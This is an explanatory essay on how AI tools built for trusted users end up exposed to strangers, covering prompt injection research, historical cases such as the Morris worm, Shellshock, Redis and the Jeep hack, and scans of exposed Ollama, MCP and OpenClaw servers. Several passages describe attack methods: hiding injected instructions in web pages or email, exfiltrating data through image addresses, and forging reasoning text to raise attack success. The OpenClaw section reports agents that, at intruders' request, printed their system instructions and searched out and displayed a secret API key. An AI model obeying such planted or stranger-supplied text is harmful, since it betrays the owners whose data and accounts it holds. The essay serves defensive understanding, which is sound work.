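# Why AI systems built for trusted inputs end up exposed to untrusted ones

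## What does it mean to build an AI system for trusted inputs?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Companies and individuals now build these models into email clients, coding tools, search engines and customer-service desks. Many of these products began as tools that a developer wrote for personal use or a company wrote for its own staff. Their users had no reason to attack them, so nobody designed them to withstand attack. The tools were later connected to mailboxes or public websites without being redesigned, and text from strangers began to reach them.

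In computer security, trusted input is text or a connection from people whom the designers assumed would not attack the system. Untrusted input is anything an outsider can write, send or plant where the system will read it. A trust assumption is the designers' belief about who can reach the system and what those people will do. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) defines trust assumptions as "explicit or implicit choices to trust a domain to behave as expected", where a domain is any part of the real world relevant to the system. The paper argues that every argument that a system is secure depends on at least one such assumption, namely that the parts of the world the analyst left out will do no harm.

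The same paper gives an example from outside AI. An executive uses a spreadsheet program, which has no security needs of its own. Once she enters confidential figures, the program, computer, office and executive together have something to protect, although nobody has changed the program. Something similar happens in drift, when a system's real inputs stop matching its trust assumption while its design stays the same. Because the cause lies in the system's surroundings, inspecting the code alone will miss it.

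A trust boundary is the line in a system where data or requests pass from less trusted parties to more trusted parts. Validation code is supposed to check data before it crosses this line. *CWE-501*, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers violations of the boundary. A violation occurs when a program mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure, and programmers then lose track of which data has been checked. A system is exposed if untrusted input can reach it, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

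### From separate messages to one sequence of tokens

An application built on a language model routinely mixes trusted and untrusted data. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email. The application first assembles the model's input, starting with the system instructions, in which the developer describes the model's job and its limits. It adds the employee's request, then fetches the email and puts it either inside the employee's message or in a separate entry for tool results. At this point the input is still a list of entries. Each entry has a role label, such as system, user or tool, and a programmer can see which part of the application supplied it.

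The model receives the list as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes as numbers. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a piece of code called the chat template does this conversion. The template surrounds each entry with control tokens, special markers that show where a turn starts and whose turn it is. These markers are a convention, so two models that share the same base model can use different ones, and the wrong set makes either model perform far worse. The template usually adds a marker at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without it, some models carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it, because a language model only continues the sequence. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* describes the exchange of messages that a person sees in a chat window as a "UI abstraction", a feature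 of the user interface.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, usually over many steps for one task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a loop. The agent receives the system instructions and the user's request, may look up background documents, may reason about a plan, and writes a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the agent reads, and the loop begins again. After several rounds, much of that text may come from neither the developer nor the user. The paper notes that an agent keeps everything in one memory with separators in between, whereas conventional programs have separate interfaces for separate kinds of input.

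Those separators carry information about the source of each part, and an outsider normally has no control over them, but models do not reliably follow them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this inside four open models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect.

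They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in which the model had written out its reasoning before answering. With the correct markers, the reasoning passages registered as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, which should have identified every word as coming from outside. The style of the text determined how it registered. Similarly, real user messages placed inside the markers for tool results still registered as user text, at 76% to 88% across the four models.

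Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, each time hiding the same command in a web page but varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least strongly as user text and in 70% where it registered most strongly. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the measurements do not show how the largest commercial models represent roles. In another of their tests, plain injected commands succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except one. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to training on familiar attack patterns. Adding counterfeit reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%.

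Sometimes the application puts text under the wrong marker. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, a listing of software flaws, includes an April 2026 advisory for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw placed the contents of certain incoming event notices in the channel for system instructions, when it should have treated them as untrusted. Only authenticated senders could misuse the flaw, but even a model that followed its markers perfectly would have given those notices too much weight.

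Experts differ somewhat on whether prompt injection can be fully prevented. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Parameterised queries solved that problem by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such division between commands and input, since it predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the same way. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan also think general safeguards are impossible with today's models, but in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, they leave open whether some future model could take commands and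 untrusted text through one channel and still be immune.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the model reads it in other content, such as a web page or an email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the direct attacker as the system's primary user and the indirect attacker as a third party who controls a resource that the system reads. In the indirect case, the primary user is often the victim.

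*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the person using it. The paper showed that this need not hold, using Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, among other systems. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The paper also describes how an attacker can deliver such instructions. The attacker can leave them on a public page for a search to retrieve, email them to an assistant that processes mail, or trick a user into copying and pasting them. The attacker can also hide them, for instance in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

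To decide whether a system's inputs can be trusted, a developer has to ask who can log in and type (direct injection) and who can write anything the system will ever read (indirect injection). Few organisations could list everyone in the second group. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes how the company's own products moved from conversations between one user and one AI to conversations that may contain material from many sources.

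The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022 to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. Many people now use the term for jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who equate the two tend to see prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and ignore it in their own applications.

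Instructions from sources other than the user can also be legitimate, as when a user asks an agent to follow a recipe. A rule that the model should obey its user and treat everything else as inert data is therefore too simple. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) allow this kind of delegation but require the agent to stay within the scope that the user gave it. They also describe harm that involves no instruction. A paper that praises itself may get a better assessment from an AI reviewer, which has to read the paper to do its job.

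### The confused deputy

The damage from an injected instruction depends on the authority of the application that carries it out. The standard account of this problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

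The compiler held some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs, such as having the compiler check file names, and finds that they would block legitimate uses or miss other sensitive files. He says of the code that wrote the debugging output, "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" The code became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

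Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user can then give the compiler only the access that the user already has. David C applies the confused deputy idea to language models, but says they differ from classical confused deputies, which engineers can repair. A language model is "inherently confusable", so a designer has to limit what it can do once someone has confused it.

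### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when that authority allows data theft. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of the three conditions blocks exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

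The outside channel is the easiest of the three to miss. An agent can leak data without sending email, because any web request can carry it. For example, stolen data can be placed in the address of an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found exfiltration flaws of this kind, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel. That fix helps less when users combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, encourages people to combine components from different makers, none of whom can see the whole combination.

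The test covers little besides data theft. An agent that can't send data outside can still follow a stranger's instruction to give its user a false summary or delete files.

### An email summariser in four stages

For example, a developer might write a summariser for colleagues at their company. Its core function takes a piece of text, places it after an instruction to summarise, sends both to a model and returns the answer. At first, staff paste in their own text.

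| Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a company login | The text an employee pastes | Show that employee a summary in plain text |

The trust assumption is reasonable here. An employee who injects instructions gets a bad summary on their own screen. Text copied from a website could contain a planted instruction, as Greshake and colleagues warned, but it could only spoil the summary.

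At stage two, the developer adds a scheduled job that collects the day's messages from an employee's mailbox and passes them to the same summariser function as one text.

| Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose email the mailbox accepts | The day's messages, confidential ones included | Show the employee a summary in plain text |

The summariser is now exposed from the first run, even if nobody attacks it. A stranger's message sits in the same sequence of tokens as a colleague's, and could cause the summary to omit a warning or present a fraudulent invoice as urgent. Two parts of the trifecta are present. The third is missing only because the summaries are displayed as plain text, and a later decision to show images in them could add it.

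At stage three, staff want the summariser to take account of linked documents and answer routine messages. So the developer gives the model one tool for following links and another for sending mail, and runs it in a loop.

| Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose email the mailbox accepts, and anyone who controls a linked page | The day's messages and the pages they link to | Show a summary, open web addresses, send mail as the employee |

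This completes the trifecta, and the summariser is now a deputy in Hardy's sense. A stranger has no right to read the employee's mail or send messages in the employee's name, but the summariser can do both, and the stranger can write to it. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email and one message leads it to send the user's bank statements to an attacker. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw messages that spread like a computer worm, with an assistant reading one and mailing copies to other people.

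At stage four, an administrator connects the summariser to the company's public support address by setting that address to forward into the mailbox, and nobody opens the summariser's source code.

| Who can write to it | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who finds the support address, and anyone who controls a linked page | Customers' messages and account details, the employee's own mail, linked pages | The same as at stage three |

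This last step increases the risk, although a yes-or-no test for the trifecta gives the same result as before because all three parts were already present. The company now invites mail from strangers and cannot reject a message just because it does not know the sender. The private data at risk now includes customers' details as well as the employee's. Honest customers also write to ask for things, such as a copy of an invoice or a change of address, so a malicious request stands out less than it would among internal mail.

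The function that joins the text to the instruction is the same at all four stages. The company has added a scheduled job, two tools and a forwarding rule around it. A reviewer who approved the function at the start could reread it at the end and find nothing new, much as Hardy's colleagues could have reread their debugging code. The reviewer could catch the change by applying a rule that David C quotes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The summariser follows this rule when staff paste in their own text. Once it reads the support mail, it should have the privileges of an unknown member of the public, but it still has those of an employee.

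## How did earlier software built for trusted users come to face hostile ones?

The drift from trusted to untrusted users is much older than language models. The early internet, the Bash command shell, the Redis database and the internal wiring of cars all began with users their designers had good reason to trust. Strangers later gained a way to reach each one, and some repairs worked much better than others.

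### The early internet and the Morris worm

The internet grew out of the Arpanet, an experimental network that the US Department of Defense's research agency set up in 1969. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), David Clark, one of the internet's architects, lists seven goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when networks or gateways failed, and the last was to account for the use of resources. In a 2013 commentary, Clark observes that the word "security" does not appear in the list, and that the paper contains no hint that someone might cause the failures on purpose. He finds this odd in retrospect. When he proposed requirements for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

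The first goal also led the architects to trust the computers attached to the network, known as hosts. If a gateway in the middle of the network kept the record of a conversation, the record would be lost when the gateway failed, so the architects kept it in the hosts at either end. Gateways could then pass traffic along without any record of the conversation, but they had few ways to check whether a host was behaving properly. According to Clark, the architects tolerated the risk because the first experiments involved only a few host implementations, which they could control.

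That control did not last. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts about 200 internet hosts in 1982, about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989. Each site was responsible for its own security, and the person in charge was often a researcher who managed the computers part-time.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The *New York Times* soon identified its author as Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes how it got in. One route was an ordinary programming error, in a service that answered queries about users without checking the length of its input. The others relied on arrangements that made sense among colleagues:

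- The standard mail program had a debugging option that let testers run programs on a remote machine. Many vendors and administrators left it switched on.
- Anyone with an account could read the file of encrypted passwords, because trying every combination would take too long. The worm tried common words instead, and some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords.
- Users could list other machines and accounts that they trusted, and anyone connecting from those needed no password. Such trust often ran both ways, so a worm on one machine could enter the next as an authorised user.

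The list of trusted machines worked as its designers intended. GAO calls it a convenience rather than a software hole, and reports that it helped the worm spread quickly within local networks after the first break-in. The wider network also worked as intended when it carried the worm's traffic, which looked like any other traffic.

The worm destroyed no files, but its copies piled up until machines could do nothing else. Each copy was supposed to check for others on the same machine, but one in seven skipped the check. At the University of Utah, the load on the gateway machine reached 100, compared with a normal load below 10. Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 came from press accounts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that 10% of its machines were infected, and the press reportedly applied that rate to the whole internet.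 A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

Programmers at Berkeley posted a first patch within about twelve hours and a fuller set that evening, but many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, which slowed delivery. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two software flaws. After a further break-in at the end of November, the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to such incidents. Spafford recommended replacing passwordless logins with a system that issues temporary credentials, but noted that people kept using the old feature because it was convenient. These measures repaired hosts and improved communication between their managers, but the network still had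 no way to deal with a misbehaving host, a gap that Clark was still describing in 2013.

### Shellshock

Bash is a shell, a program that runs the commands people type on Linux and similar systems. Other programs also start it in the background to run commands for them. When one program starts another, it passes on environment variables, named values that hold such things as the user's language settings. Bash could also use these variables to pass functions, short named pieces of code, from one copy of itself to another. Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered the resulting flaw, used old release notes to trace its origin to August 1989 and the release of Bash 1.03 (Chazelas, 2014, *Shellshock timeline*).

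When Bash started, it treated as code any environment variable whose value had the form of a function. This was reasonable if only the user, or a program acting for the user, could set the variables. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, points out that security specialists expect a system to be compromised anyway if an attacker can set any variable to any value, because some variables determine which programs run.

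Later software put outsiders' text into environment variables. The Common Gateway Interface, an early standard for running programs on a website, tells a web server to copy parts of each visitor's request into these variables and then start a script. The script was meant to check the values before using them, but if Bash ran the script, Bash processed them first. Red Hat's *Bash specially crafted environment variables code injection attack* (2014) lists other routes, including remote logins that allow only certain commands, and computers that accept their network settings from a server. *When shellshock was introduced how bad was it then*, a question-and-answer page from 2014, notes that none of the common remote routes existed when the feature first appeared. According to the official description of the flaw, as reproduced in CIRCL's *gsd-2014-6271*, in each route a program sets the variables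 "across a privilege boundary from Bash execution".

The flaw remained for 25 years. In *Stéphane Chazelas* (2014), a reply on a security mailing list, Chazelas says he had been thinking about a different flaw, one that outsiders could reach through restricted remote logins. He remembered that Bash could import functions, wondered how its author had implemented this, and realised that the simplest method would leave a large security hole. He worked this out without reading Bash's source code or studying an attack, and he had no reason to believe that anyone had exploited the flaw before. Michal Zalewski, a security researcher whom Wheeler quotes, says that auditing Bash would not have occurred to most people. He blames the lack of a threat model, an account of who might attack and how, because the feature's designer had not considered that untrusted data might appear in a variable.

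The first patch came out with the public announcement on 24 September 2014. It stopped Bash from running commands that followed the end of a function, but Bash still interpreted every variable whose value looked like a function. Outsiders could therefore still send text to Bash's code interpreter, which nobody had written to withstand attack. Tavis Ormandy, another researcher, found a second flaw the same day, and others soon found four more. By 26 September, according to Red Hat, attackers were exploiting the second flaw. Attackers also used Shellshock to build a network of hijacked machines that scanned and attacked systems at the internet company Akamai and the US Department of Defense.

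Florian Weimer of Red Hat wrote the fix that lasted. With his patch, Bash looks for functions only in variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix. Website visitors can set the values of certain variables but not their names, so their text no longer reaches the interpreter. Bash's maintainer adopted a version of the patch on 27 September. The developers of FreeBSD and NetBSD, two other operating systems, turned off automatic function importing altogether.

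Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, were less exposed from the start. Years earlier, their developers had switched most scripts from Bash to dash, a shell with about an eighth as much code, mainly for speed. Dash did not import functions, so the switch also removed most of the danger.

People who agreed on the facts still disagreed about who was at fault. In a 2015 exchange on a Unix history mailing list, Erik Fair blamed the programmers who had written web scripts without cleaning the data they received. Random832 (2015), in *Interesting post by Rob Pike in 1985*, replied that programmers could not clean the data properly without knowing exactly which strings Bash was looking for, since Bash would import a function even from variables meant to hold strangers' data. Random832 has the better argument, because a script's author could not reasonably be expected to defend against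 an undocumented feature that acted before the script started.

### Redis and protected mode

Unlike Bash's developers, the developers of Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, stated their trust assumption. On the security page of the documentation, they describe Redis as designed for access by "trusted clients inside trusted environments" and advise against exposing it directly to the internet. A typical Redis server sits behind a web application, which receives the public's requests and determines which commands to send to the database. For years, Redis therefore required no password by default and accepted connections on all of its machine's network addresses.

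On a private network, these defaults saved time. But developers also installed Redis on rented cloud servers with public addresses, where, without a firewall, anyone on the internet could connect and steal or delete data. *A few things about Redis security*, a November 2015 blog post by Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, showed that a stranger could also take over the machine. Redis let any client change where the database saved its data, so a client could make it write a file containing the client's own login key where the operating system looked for approved keys. Each feature worked as intended, but the database was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own permissions to write the file for someone who had none.

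Sanfilippo did not regard this as a bug, because the documentation had told operators to keep strangers out, but he accepted that many had not done so. Redis 3.2, released in May 2016, introduced protected mode. If an operator has set neither a password nor a specific network address, the server answers only programs on the same machine. Anyone connecting from elsewhere gets an error message with instructions for configuring access.

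Protected mode changes what happens when an operator does nothing, which is probably the most common mistake. It does not help on older versions, and an operator who finds that a second server cannot connect can switch it off. The standard Redis package for Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers, ships with protected mode off so that other containers can reach the database. If the operator then opens the container's port to the outside, the database is exposed again.

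Tens of thousands of Redis servers were still open years after protected mode made the default safer. In 2022 the internet-scanning company Censys counted 350,675 Redis services on the public internet, of which 39,405, or about 11%, required no authentication. Almost half of the unprotected ones showed signs of an attempted compromise. In October 2025 the security company Wiz reported about 330,000 exposed servers, about 60,000 of them without authentication. The two companies may have counted differently, so we can't conclude from these figures that the problem grew. We also can't tell from them how many more servers would have been open without protected mode, which may have prevented a great deal of exposure.

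Wiz published its count together with a report of a serious flaw in the part of Redis that runs clients' scripts. The flaw had been in the code for about 13 years, and it let anyone who could run scripts escape their sandbox and take control of the machine. On a server without a password, anyone who could connect could do this. The developers fixed the flaw. They had already restricted the trick with the save location in Redis 7, released in 2022, which stops clients from changing that setting while the server is running unless the operator permits it. Both changes guard against hostile clients, which the original design had not required.

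### The Jeep's internal network

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes, steering and locks. Most of them communicate over a shared set of wires called a CAN bus, which the German company Bosch introduced in 1986. A message on the bus carries an identifier for the kind of information it contains, but nothing that proves who sent it. Every computer on the bus can read the message, and those that recognise the identifier act on it. Some units apply checks, such as refusing certain diagnostic commands while the car is moving. Otherwise, the design relies on attackers needing physical access to the car, and anyone with that access could more easily do harm by cutting a brake line.

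Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, showed in 2013 that a laptop plugged into a Ford or a Toyota could interfere with its brakes and steering. Toyota replied that it focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. This reflected an assumption that devices connected inside the car could be trusted. But researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington had already shown in 2011 that they could take over a car through its built-in cellular connection.

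Miller and Valasek then looked for a wireless route of their own, and *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes the one they found in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The car's entertainment unit connected to the internet over the mobile network of the American carrier Sprint. A service inside the unit, meant for communication between its own programs, also accepted connections from the mobile network and required no password. Through this service, the researchers could run commands on the unit's main chip from any device on Sprint's network, without having touched the car.

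The main chip could not send arbitrary messages to the brakes, because a second chip in the entertainment unit handled communication with the CAN bus. But the second chip accepted new software from the main chip without checking that it came from the manufacturer. Miller and Valasek replaced that software with a modified version that let them send their own messages on the bus. In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack with Andy Greenberg, a *WIRED* reporter who had agreed to drive the Jeep. They were in a house miles away when they cut its acceleration on a motorway. They later disabled its brakes at low speed in a car park.

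Sprint blocked the connections on its network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Both measures blocked the route into the cars, but the internal network still accepted messages without checking who sent them. In the 2018 model year, Fiat Chrysler began installing a separate security gateway between the outward-facing parts of its cars and the internal network. This was a more thorough repair because it was designed to protect the internal network even if someone took control of the entertainment unit again.

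### What carries over to language models

Strangers reached these systems in different ways. Web developers reused Bash, an old component, in a setting its author had not foreseen. The internet grew until its users no longer knew one another, and Redis operators moved a private service onto that larger network. Car makers added an entertainment unit that acted as a gateway to a trusted network, which they left unchanged. The email summariser described earlier went through all three changes on a smaller scale.

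The old repairs transfer least well to cases of reuse. Weimer's patch worked because Bash could ignore every variable without the special name, whatever its value. Role markers label a model's input in a similar way, but the model still processes all the text, and Ye and colleagues found that the text's style can outweigh the marker. Filters that search for known attack phrases are closer to the first Bash patch, which blocked one dangerous form of input and left the interpreter open to others. Wheeler gives a short test for whether a copy of Bash still accepts functions from ordinary variables, but there is no equivalent for a model, because attacks on it succeed at some rate, which can change with the wording.

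When the danger comes from connections, a larger network poses much the same problem for AI as it did for Redis. A program that runs a language model can require a password or accept only connections from localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. These measures work because they act before the model reads anything. They have the same limits as Redis's protected mode, since old installations keep their old settings and operators can override the new ones. They offer much less protection when text arrives through a channel that is meant to be open. A customer who emails a support address never connects to the model's server, so a password there would not keep the customer's text out.

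The Jeep's gateway is the nearest precedent for an agent with access to internal systems. A company's billing software may accept any request from the agent because, until recently, only employees could make such requests. If a stranger's text can steer the agent, the stranger's requests arrive with the agent's credentials, just as Miller and Valasek's messages arrived on a bus that could not identify their sender. A separate checkpoint between the agent and the billing software can help if the agent cannot rewrite the checkpoint's rules the way the Jeep's main chip rewrote the neighbouring chip's software.

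Such a checkpoint is harder to design than the one in a car. Engineers can list the messages that an entertainment unit needs to send and block the rest. An agent's tool calls also have a fixed format, so a company can block the ones that issue refunds or delete records. But the agent would use the same tool to send an invoice to the customer who asked for it or to a thief, and the only difference may be an address that the agent took from an email. To tell the two apart, the checkpoint needs information about who is entitled to the invoice.

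The closest parallels to prompt injection are features that attackers used as designed, such as the lists of trusted machines that allowed passwordless logins in 1988 and the Redis command for moving saved data. A language model that follows an instruction in an email is likewise doing what its makers trained it to do. Programmers could correct the faulty length check that let in the Morris worm and lose nothing useful, but removing passwordless logins would have taken away a convenience that users valued. Many sites kept these logins even after the worm.

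## How do AI tools meant for one machine end up on the open internet?

A program that accepts connections must specify which of the computer's network addresses to listen on. Tools for personal use often listen only on localhost, written 127.0.0.1, so only programs running on the same machine can connect. Many developers leave out a password because anyone who can already run programs on the machine could usually do more harm directly than through the tool.

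The problem starts when the owner wants to reach the tool from somewhere else. A phone cannot connect to a laptop's localhost, because on the phone that address means the phone itself. The same is true of a colleague's computer, and normally of a container on the same laptop, which has its own localhost. A quick fix is to change the tool's listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept connections on every address the machine has. A home router normally still blocks connections from outside, but on a rented cloud server without a firewall, the tool is then open to the whole internet with no password, as many Redis servers were.

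### Ollama

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine (localhost) by default, but an owner can change that with one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by Censys and the security company research team SentinelLABS, measured how many owners had done so. The researchers scanned the internet over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

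Most of these hosts did not stay long. The scans picked up 36% of them only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This smaller group is a better guide to how many servers a stranger could count on finding than the full count, which is a total for most of a year. Some of the short-lived hosts may be the same home computers under new addresses, because many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses.

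Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can run prompts on it while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS expects criminals to use such servers for spam and phishing, since no provider is watching for abuse. The researchers also found pairs of models that people typically install to search their own documents, although the presence of these models alone does not show that any documents were accessible.

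More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most severe risk when combined with missing authentication. In Ollama, the tool-calling label means that an installed model can write a tool request in the right format. A separate program has to carry out the request, and the scan could not show whether a host had such a program or what it could access. A stranger could therefore have used the owner's tools through Ollama on at most about 48% of the hosts, and the true share may be much lower.

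The researchers often could not tell who was responsible for a host. Under one classification, 56% of hosts were on telecom networks, which include home broadband. Under another, 32% were on home and telecom networks and 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% of hosts fitted no category. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but a security team may have nobody to contact about a computer in someone's home.

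### MCP servers

An MCP server is a small program that connects a model to a tool or data source. In the simplest setup, the AI application starts the server on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly, so there is no network connection for a stranger to use. A developer can also run the server as a web service so that people elsewhere can use it. Anyone who finds its address can then send it requests, unless the developer has added a login.

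The first version of the MCP specification, published in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the protocol's origins as a tool for local use. A revision in March 2025 required remote servers that authenticate to use OAuth, a standard that lets people grant an application access to their accounts without handing over a password. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that authentication itself remained optional, and that a developer who follows the standard one-line setup gets a web server without it. Padilla compares this with the early defaults of the Redis database.

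Zhou and colleagues looked for remote servers in two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one the opening message of the MCP protocol, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They manually checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and about 30% used OAuth.

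The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. Anyone could use it to query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Requiring a login did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

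Padilla, working alone, ran four scans in July 2026, drawing candidates from eleven sources, including package registries and public lists of MCP servers. The scans confirmed 640 distinct servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them in depth. Of those 414, 91.8% had no OAuth, but many of these used tokens or keys instead. In the one scan that distinguished servers without OAuth from servers without any authentication, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. The in-depth tests left out servers that refused the opening message, so the sample probably contains too few well-protected ones.

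The two studies found that about 41% and 23% of servers had no authentication. Their samples were collected from different places at different times, and neither represents all MCP servers, so the true share could lie outside that range. Both figures are high for programs that can act on other systems. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no authentication.

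Many of the servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review. That could explain the disappearances, but so could laptops going to sleep and cloud platforms removing temporary previews. Of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated most dangerous, only nine (22%) had gone. If that pattern holds in larger samples, short lifetimes reduce exposure least among the most dangerous servers.

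### OpenClaw and the reverse proxy

The personal agent OpenClaw is an example of a tool that can be exposed even while it listens only on localhost. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first released it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and renamed it OpenClaw a few days later. The owner chats with the agent and changes its settings through a web page called the control panel. By default, the panel is available only on the machine running OpenClaw, and the project's documentation assumes a single trusted operator.

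In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, Cruz describes a typical setup, in which the owner rents a cloud server to reach the agent from anywhere. The installer offers three main choices: the local machine only, a private network, or "LAN". The "LAN" option makes OpenClaw listen on every address, including a cloud server's public one, even though the name suggests a home or office network.

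The owner's first visit from outside fails because OpenClaw requires the device's identity, which browsers withhold from unencrypted pages. The error message names a setting that turns off this requirement. An owner who changes the setting still needs a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

Other owners install a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on to another program. This setup is respectable and very common, because the proxy can add encryption and the program behind it can keep listening only on localhost. But when a visitor connects to the proxy, the proxy opens a second connection to OpenClaw and copies the visitor's request into it. This second connection comes from 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address. OpenClaw checked that address and trusted local connections without a login, so it treated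 a stranger on the internet as the owner.

The address check correctly showed that the connection came from the same machine. But the designers had used the address to identify a person, which works only if no program on the machine forwards requests for anyone else. A proxy usually adds the visitor's real address to the request in a header, a labelled line of extra information. This helps only if the program behind the proxy reads the header and there is reason to trust it.

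On 25 January 2026 a security researcher used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the title of the control panel's web page, and found hundreds of panels. According to MITRE's case record, the proxy problem let the researcher into panels whose owners had turned authentication on. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) does not name the researcher, but the details match experiments by Jamieson O'Reilly that 404 Media reported.

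The panels displayed a configuration file that held credentials in plain text. Across several installations, these included keys for Anthropic's models, tokens for Telegram bots, Slack logins and codes for linking a new device to a Signal account. O'Reilly could also type to the agent. At his request, it printed its system instructions and a list of further secrets, and gave him a command line with full control of its container. According to the case record, he could then have, for example, downloaded entire histories of private conversations or sent messages in the owner's name.

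It is unclear how many of the panels had the proxy problem. HackingPassion, a security blog, puts O'Reilly's total at more than 1,800, while MITRE says "hundreds". The blog reports that eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication and the rest fell somewhere in between.

Cruz tested how much an intruder could get from an agent by sending requests to one of Bitsight's own installations. The first request, for the configuration file, did not reveal the key to the company's Anthropic account. After the second, the agent searched files and environment variables until it found the key, then displayed it.

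### Repairing localhost trust

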